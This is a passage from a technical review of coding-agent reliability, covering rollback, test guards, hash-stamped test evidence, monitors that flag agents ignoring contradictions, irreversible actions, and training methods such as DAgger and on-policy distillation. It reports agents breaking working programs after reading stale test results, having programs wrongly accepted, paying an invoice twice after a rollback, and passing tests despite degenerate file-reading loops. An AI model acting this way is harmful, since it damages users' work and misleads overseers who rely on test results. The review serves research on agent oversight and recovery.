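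An agent that saves checkpoints only at user prompts may have no restore point between the start of a long episode and its end. Gemini CLI would have one just before step 12. Restoring it also brings back the old conversation and proposes the original tool call again, so the user has to reject or change that call to avoid the same mistake.

### Recovering a fix that the agent destroyed

The clearest case for checkpoints is the five destroyed patches that exactly matched the developers' fix. Kim and colleagues confirmed afterwards that all five pass the benchmark's tests, but no agent rolled back and continued.

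The direct gain would be small. The five cases came from 3,500 runs, so recovering all five would raise the average success rate by 0.14 percentage points. Recovering the 25 close matches as well would bring the gain to about 0.9 points. Kim and colleagues tried to test the close matches, but errors in reconstructing the patches made the results unusable.

A working system would also need to recognise when to save. Kim and colleagues identified the right moment by comparing each edit with the developers' fix. A system could instead run the tests that expose the bug each time it makes a relevant edit, but this could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40, and agents usually don't have those tests.

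The same paper tested whether GPT-5 could benefit from other models' runs. When GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of six other models had opened, the harness told it the file was relevant. Its success rate rose from 66% to 69%, with 39 tasks gained and 24 lost (p = 0.08). The gain could be due to chance, and it isn't evidence for rollback or for choosing among finished patches, because the agent did neither.

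### Guarding a program that already works

Gao and colleagues ran a live trial of a guard that accepts a new version of a program only if it passes a set of tests, and otherwise keeps the last version that passed. They started Qwen2.5-7B from a correct and a wrong version of each of the 27 functions in their frozen-program experiment, and allowed up to three revisions per run. They did five runs from each starting version with the guard and five without it, for a total of 540 runs.

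| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |

All 13 broken programs came from three of the 27 functions, so the drop to zero wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.25). The guard may have blocked some repairs, because it discards an improved version that still fails a test even if the next revision could have fixed the remaining errors.

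Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many programs are correct to begin with. If that share is q, the trial's rates imply that the guard changes the share of correct programs at the end by:

0.096q − 0.052(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above about 0.35, so the guard would help most with programs that probably work already. But Gao and colleagues used a stricter measure of success, which also required the system to accept the correct program as finished. By that measure, successes fell from 219 to 211 of 270. The drop could be due to chance, but the trial couldn't rule out a loss of more than 5 percentage points, and it missed its preregistered target.

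Gao and colleagues also tested a guard on 24 bugs in real projects. Four models each made 288 attempts, and the system accepted only 4 to 12 programs per model as finished. That is too few to measure the guard's benefit, but wrong programs can pass a guard, which only preserves qualities that its tests check. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the system accepted three programs without the guard, all correct. With the guard it accepted nine, including six wrong programs that had passed the guard's tests.

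### Deciding when to roll back

Test results are still a much better guide to whether a program is correct than the agent's assessment. Gao and colleagues replayed 900 recorded runs under different stopping rules. When the system stopped as soon as the model declared the program finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Requiring the visible tests to pass as well reduced this to 2.4%.

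A harness can make sure that a test result describes the current program by attaching a hash, a short code computed from the program's text. Any edit changes the hash. Gao and colleagues write the evidence as:

E = (h_code, h_suite, execution_id, payload)

Here h_code and h_suite are hashes of the program and its tests, execution_id identifies the run, and the payload is the result. If h_code doesn't match the current program, the harness must refresh the result, keep the program unchanged or hand the decision to someone else.

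In the frozen-program experiment, this rule would have blocked all 46 cases in which a model broke a correct program after reading a stale trace. The design guaranteed this result, because every stale trace came from a different version. A second rule would let the model state that no change was needed. Together, the two rules would have cut the number of broken programs from 19 to 2 for the 7B model and from 69 to 33 for the 14B model. The remaining cases involved no outdated report, so better labels on the evidence couldn't have prevented them. Testing each new version and keeping the old one if the new one failed would have caught all but two of the original 88.

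Hashes don't help when the test is wrong. In the milliseconds example, the test passed on the same code that is in the workspace, so the hash matches. A hash of the code also doesn't reflect changes made to a database after the test ran.

An agent's reasoning could also trigger a rollback. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for places where an agent acknowledges a conflict and then acts without resolving it. In one run, the agent had to reconstruct a network of causes in which no other variable caused U, but its algorithm produced two arrows pointing into U. The agent noted the contradiction and reversed the arrows without asking whether the algorithm's other conclusions were reliable.

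Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 44 runs by a Qwen3.5 model and flagged 16 for this pattern. The failure rate was 94% for flagged runs and 46% for the others. For runs by Gemma4-31B, the rates were 75% and 55%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.31).

A simple count of words such as "but" and "however" separated the Qwen runs about as well, with failure rates of 90% and 39%. Pandya and colleagues also didn't check the flags against human judgements, so the judge may be detecting general signs of difficulty.

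The flags have further limits as a rollback trigger. The judge read complete runs, while a live monitor would have only the steps taken so far. The judge missed 13 of the 28 Qwen failures, and in the failed runs it did flag, the first flag typically came 84% of the way through. Nobody tested whether rolling back at a flag would have prevented the failure. Jain and Vedam showed for restarts that predicting failure accurately does not guarantee that intervening helps.

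A trigger also doesn't determine how far back to go. In the invented example, a monitor might flag the agent's change to the timeout at step 60, but restoring step 59 would leave the helper, the retry code and the misleading test in place, so the harness would have to return to step 11.

### The cost of going back

Returning to step 11 would also discard any good work from the next 49 steps. An agent that understood the mistake could instead correct the helper, the retry code, the test and the configuration. Rollback is more attractive when nobody knows how far an error has spread, or when most of the later work depends on that error.

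In some products, restoring a checkpoint discards the user's work as well as the agent's. According to Kiro's *Never lose your way*, a restore resets every affected file completely, so it removes any fix the user has made elsewhere in those files since the checkpoint.

A system can reduce this loss by keeping the abandoned version. Replit lets users return to a later version after a rollback, and OpenAI saves a snapshot before Codex deletes a worktree. The agent could then retrieve a useful function from the abandoned attempt, though it might also bring back the old error.

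The lessons from an attempt can be useful even when its code is not worth keeping. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together, then gives the agent a separate memory of earlier attempts. As with other notes, a wrong explanation in that memory could mislead the agent on its next attempt.

### Actions that can't be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to undo them. The examples below are illustrations.

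| Effect of the action | Example | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a file | Nothing to undo |
| Has an exact inverse | Renaming a file | Rename it back |
| Can only be compensated for | Paying a supplier | Request a refund, perhaps with a fee |
| Can't be compensated for | Sending a secret to a stranger | No remedy |

Let ρ be the share of a task's actions in the first two rows. In a run of n steps, on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions have no free or exact undo. With ρ = 0.95 and 200 steps, that is at least ten actions. *Revisable by Design* concludes that only better tools, not a better model, can make these actions easier to undo. This is true once the agent has acted, but a better model might avoid some of them.

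Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each tool declare its inverse, who is allowed to restore the old state, what compensation costs, and how long recovery remains possible. A deleted file might be recoverable for 30 days, for instance, but only by an administrator.

Rolling back can lead an agent to repeat an irreversible action. If an agent pays an invoice and the harness then restores an earlier context, the agent no longer sees the payment and may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* describes ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what the agent repeats after a restore. This record has to stay outside the snapshot, or the rollback would erase it.

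The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent state. Methods for undoing external effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

The remaining option is to stop the action before it happens. Planarian rejects remote calls that it can't undo, and its prototype can undo only database operations. *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible each call is and, according to *Can You Undo It?*, blocks calls that score below a threshold. A strict threshold would stop an agent from sending any email, including one the user asked for.

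Delaying the action is less restrictive. An agent can draft an email or prepare a payment, and the harness can release it once the rest of the work has passed its checks. Until then, a rollback leaves nothing to undo outside the workspace. But the action can't be delayed when the agent's next step depends on the recipient's reply.

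## Training agents on the states they create

Restarts, rollbacks and guards leave the model unchanged. A developer can also train the model on situations that its own behaviour produces, so that they are familiar when they come up in use. For a coding agent, the training data would include projects that the agent's own edits have damaged, along with examples of what to do next.

### The DAgger algorithm

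DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the classic method of this kind. Ross and colleagues describe it as N rounds of collecting data and retraining:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any learner policy.
2. In round i, let the expert choose each action with probability β(i) and the current learner choose it otherwise.
3. Run this mixture for several episodes of T steps.
4. For every situation that came up, record what the expert would do there, even if the learner chose the action.
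5. Add these records to D and keep all the earlier ones.
6. Train the next learner on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, return the learner that does best on validation data.

Usually β(1) is 1, so the first round is ordinary imitation. In the version that often works best, the expert stops acting after that round and only supplies labels. If the learner then steers a car towards the edge of the track, the car goes there, and the dataset gains an example of how the expert would steer back.

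After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the learners satisfies:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

As before, u is the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert takes over afterwards. The new term ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations visited during training. If no policy that the model can represent imitates the expert well in those situations, ε_N stays high and the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

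This method requires an expert who can label any situation, including a half-broken project that the expert would never have created. Foster and colleagues note that such access can be costly or impossible. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert during the learner's runs can't improve on plain imitation with the logarithmic loss in the worst case. Querying may still help in practice, for instance when the runs reach situations that the demonstrations missed.

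### Exposure bias

Language models first learn from text that others wrote, but in use their input also includes their own output, as it did for the model that broke the pattern of an alternating string. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own runs addresses the mismatch, because the training contexts contain the model's own mistakes and runs that recover from them earn more reward. This may help explain why thinking models ignored old errors in the running-sum task. But the feedback is sparse, because one reward for a whole run doesn't show which step went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares this to playing chess without a coach, and compares imitating a stronger model to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

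### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation combines the two. The student model writes the text, and a stronger teacher model computes how likely each of the student's tokens was, given the text before it. The penalty for a token is:

log π_student(token) − log π_teacher(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. The penalty averaged over the student's samples is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher. DAgger needs an action from the expert in each situation, whereas here the teacher only scores the action the student took.

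On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 team, which first trained a model on a teacher's outputs until it scored 55.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. The test used single problems without tools, so the results show efficient learning but don't measure how well a model recovers from earlier mistakes.

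In one example, the correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan was zero, because they melt, but the student treated it as pure arithmetic. The penalty, which is based on the teacher's probabilities, fell on the tokens that began the wrong approach but not on the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. The student can learn from this to avoid the first mistake, but not to recover from it if the teacher would have continued the mistake too.

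### When the teacher is also on unfamiliar ground

A student's long run may contain situations that are new to the teacher too. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, cut off students' answers at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student would have been when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. The teacher's unfamiliarity with the student's text may not explain the whole drop, because a longer prefix also leaves less of the answer to change.

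The same researchers trained a student with six limits on answer length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages. Under the longest limit, the student's predictions became erratic first at the end of its answers and then progressively earlier in them.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the teacher assigned lower probability to the student agent's text with every turn, and that training for longer barely helped. They conclude that the teacher's supervision becomes unreliable. The low probabilities don't establish this, because a reliable teacher would also assign low probability to bad actions.

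Their remedy mixes teacher and student turns, an idea borrowed from DAgger. The teacher takes every turn at first, its share falls to zero over the first 80% of training, and the student then acts alone. They tested students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. The average success rate was 25.5% higher in relative terms than with ordinary on-policy distillation, a gain of about 4 percentage points. For the largest student, the rate rose from 21.1% to 25.4%.

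Keeping the teacher involved throughout worked less well than gradually withdrawing it. When the teacher's share stayed fixed, raising it from 25% to 75% improved the 1.7-billion-parameter student's partial-credit score but lowered its success rate from 16.1% to 14.8%. With gradual withdrawal, the success rate was 19.9%. The students seem to need practice finishing tasks from situations they created without the teacher.

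Another approach is to apply the teacher's supervision selectively. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) varies when and how strongly it applies that supervision. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) lets the teacher act briefly where it and the student disagree, then has the student continue. It judges the teacher's correction by whether the student's later behaviour moves closer to the teacher's preferences.

### DAgger for coding agents

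Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tested DAgger on software issues. A 30-billion-parameter teacher model labelled every turn, whether it or the student had acted, and took a smaller share of the actions over time. The table shows the percentage of 466 SWE-bench Verified issues that each student solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
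| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger leads on-policy distillation by 17 or 18 issues. Chance could explain part of that lead, but DAgger is ahead for both students. The low figures for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret, because it used only 293 training tasks while the other methods used 2,338.

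The researchers also measured how far the 4B student differed from the teacher in situations the student had created. With imitation, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. Compared with the success rates, this is more direct evidence that DAgger reduces the mismatch it was designed to address.

Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler method, in which the student starts a task and the expert takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. The student trains only on the expert's part of each run, so it sees the consequences of its mistakes without learning to repeat them. Because the expert finishes the task, tests can also filter out failed runs, which wouldn't be possible if the expert supplied only single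 actions. Compared with imitating complete expert runs, this method raised the success rate by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The students ended up solving 20.8% and 40.0% of issues, so each gained a few percentage points.

### Training with planted mistakes

A developer can also write mistakes into the training contexts. Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the user's turns or the model's own earlier turns, then rewarded the model for answering multiple-choice questions correctly. They trained three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters this way, and trained comparison models with the same reinforcement learning but no planted mistakes.

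The paper reports 43% higher accuracy than standard training after the model's own errors and 60% higher after user errors. These are relative gains. Averaging the published scores over models and tasks gives smaller changes in percentage points, and a slightly lower relative gain for the model's own errors:

| Source of the wrong answer | Standard training | With planted mistakes | Gain in points | Relative gain |
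|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's earlier turns | 40.9% | 56.4% | 15.5 | 38% |
| The user | 32.6% | 52.2% | 19.6 | 60% |

One odd result inflates the gain after user errors. Standard training lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 72% to 14% when the user suggested a wrong answer. If that training had left the model's scores on the reasoning tests unchanged, the overall gain would be about 46%. The benefit also varied by task. Qwen3-4B gained about 20 points on questions about social situations but nothing on the reasoning tests.

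On multiple-choice questions, a model can also improve its score by learning that the answer already in the context is wrong, which eliminates one option. If the planted answers were always wrong, training may have taught the model to reject earlier answers, which would lower its accuracy whenever an earlier answer was right. Nam and colleagues add that the gains don't necessarily carry over to repeated attempts at a problem the model can't solve. The model may avoid repeating its old answers without finding a better one.

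### Summaries that change during training

Training an agent on its own runs is harder when the agent summarises its history, because each update to the model also changes the summaries it will read in later runs. A weak summary can omit a fact the agent needs and cause it to fail, and training on that failure can make later summaries worse.

Shao and colleagues argue that this violates a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, that observations don't depend on the policy. That overstates the point, since a policy always influences which situations it encounters. Here, though, the policy writes the observation itself, which is unusual.

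Their system, FoldAct, keeps the full history h(t) in storage while the agent works from the shortened context s(t). It then adds a consistency loss:

L = average of Σ KL(π(· | s(t)) ‖ π(· | h(t)))

For each token the agent wrote, training compares the token's probability given the summary with its probability given the full history, and penalises the difference. This penalty pushes the agent to act from the summary as it would from the full history.

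In the published curves for a 7-billion-parameter search agent, training without this loss produced long, repetitive output after about step 50 and collapsed at step 173. With the loss, training stayed stable. Exact-match accuracy rose from 26.7% to 29.5% on questions that require combining several facts, and hardly changed on another set (29.2% and 29.0%). Each training step took 934 seconds instead of 98, because the model also has to process the full histories.

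The consistency loss uses the full history as the standard, including any mistakes in it. In the example of the helper that returns milliseconds, the agent with its complete transcript was already assuming that the project used milliseconds, so the loss would barely penalize a summary that preserves this assumption. FoldAct also rewards summaries that the agent used in a successful run, so it can reward a summary that dropped an important rule if breaking the rule didn't affect the score.

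### Discounting the model's own actions

A model can also treat its own action as evidence of something only the expert knew, an error called self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues propose correcting this with two training signals. For observations, the model learns to predict what happened. For actions, the model samples its own action and adds it to the history, but its loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. They call this second signal counterfactual teaching.

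In the puzzle of the prize and the frog, the model would now open boxes without knowing where the prize is and find a frog half the time. It would learn that its own choice of box is not evidence of what the box contains. The model can't learn this from recorded demonstrations, because the rest of the recording no longer applies once the model opens a different box from the expert.

The procedure resembles DAgger, but the expert needs access to the hidden fact. In on-policy distillation, the teacher usually receives the same context as the student, so it may draw the same false conclusion from the student's helper. Li, Zuo and colleagues mention newer methods in which a model is given privileged information and acts as its own teacher. For the coding agent, that information could be a note that the project measures time in seconds.

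### What the training runs leave out

Training on an agent's own runs covers common situations much better than rare ones. A situation that arises in one of 10,000 runs has a 79% chance of never appearing in 2,338 runs, one for each training task in the DAgger experiment. An agent that millions of people use would still encounter it regularly. As an agent improves, it can also produce fewer examples of recovering from mistakes, because it makes fewer of them. DAgger limits this problem by keeping the data from earlier rounds, when the agent made more mistakes.

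Long episodes are a related gap. Lauffer and colleagues always switched to the expert within the first 30 turns, although coding runs can last 80, so their training data contained no states that the student had reached by acting alone for more than 30 turns. They found that the student's histories were still diverging from the expert's after that point. Li, Qiang and colleagues suggest that running out of context is the main remaining obstacle for their DAgger agent, but they base this on the 2% of runs that ended without a submission. In most of its failures, the agent submitted an incorrect patch.

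Training can't correct an error that the grader also misses, and may reinforce it. Lauffer and colleagues found that some student runs passed all the tests but contained long loops of reading the same files, and that training on these runs could severely damage performance. They had to remove them with a separate filter. A filter that simple wouldn't catch the millisecond helper if the tests also measured time in milliseconds. If the teacher accepted the helper too, it would approve each step, the run would pass, and the student would become more likely to repeat the mistake in the next project.
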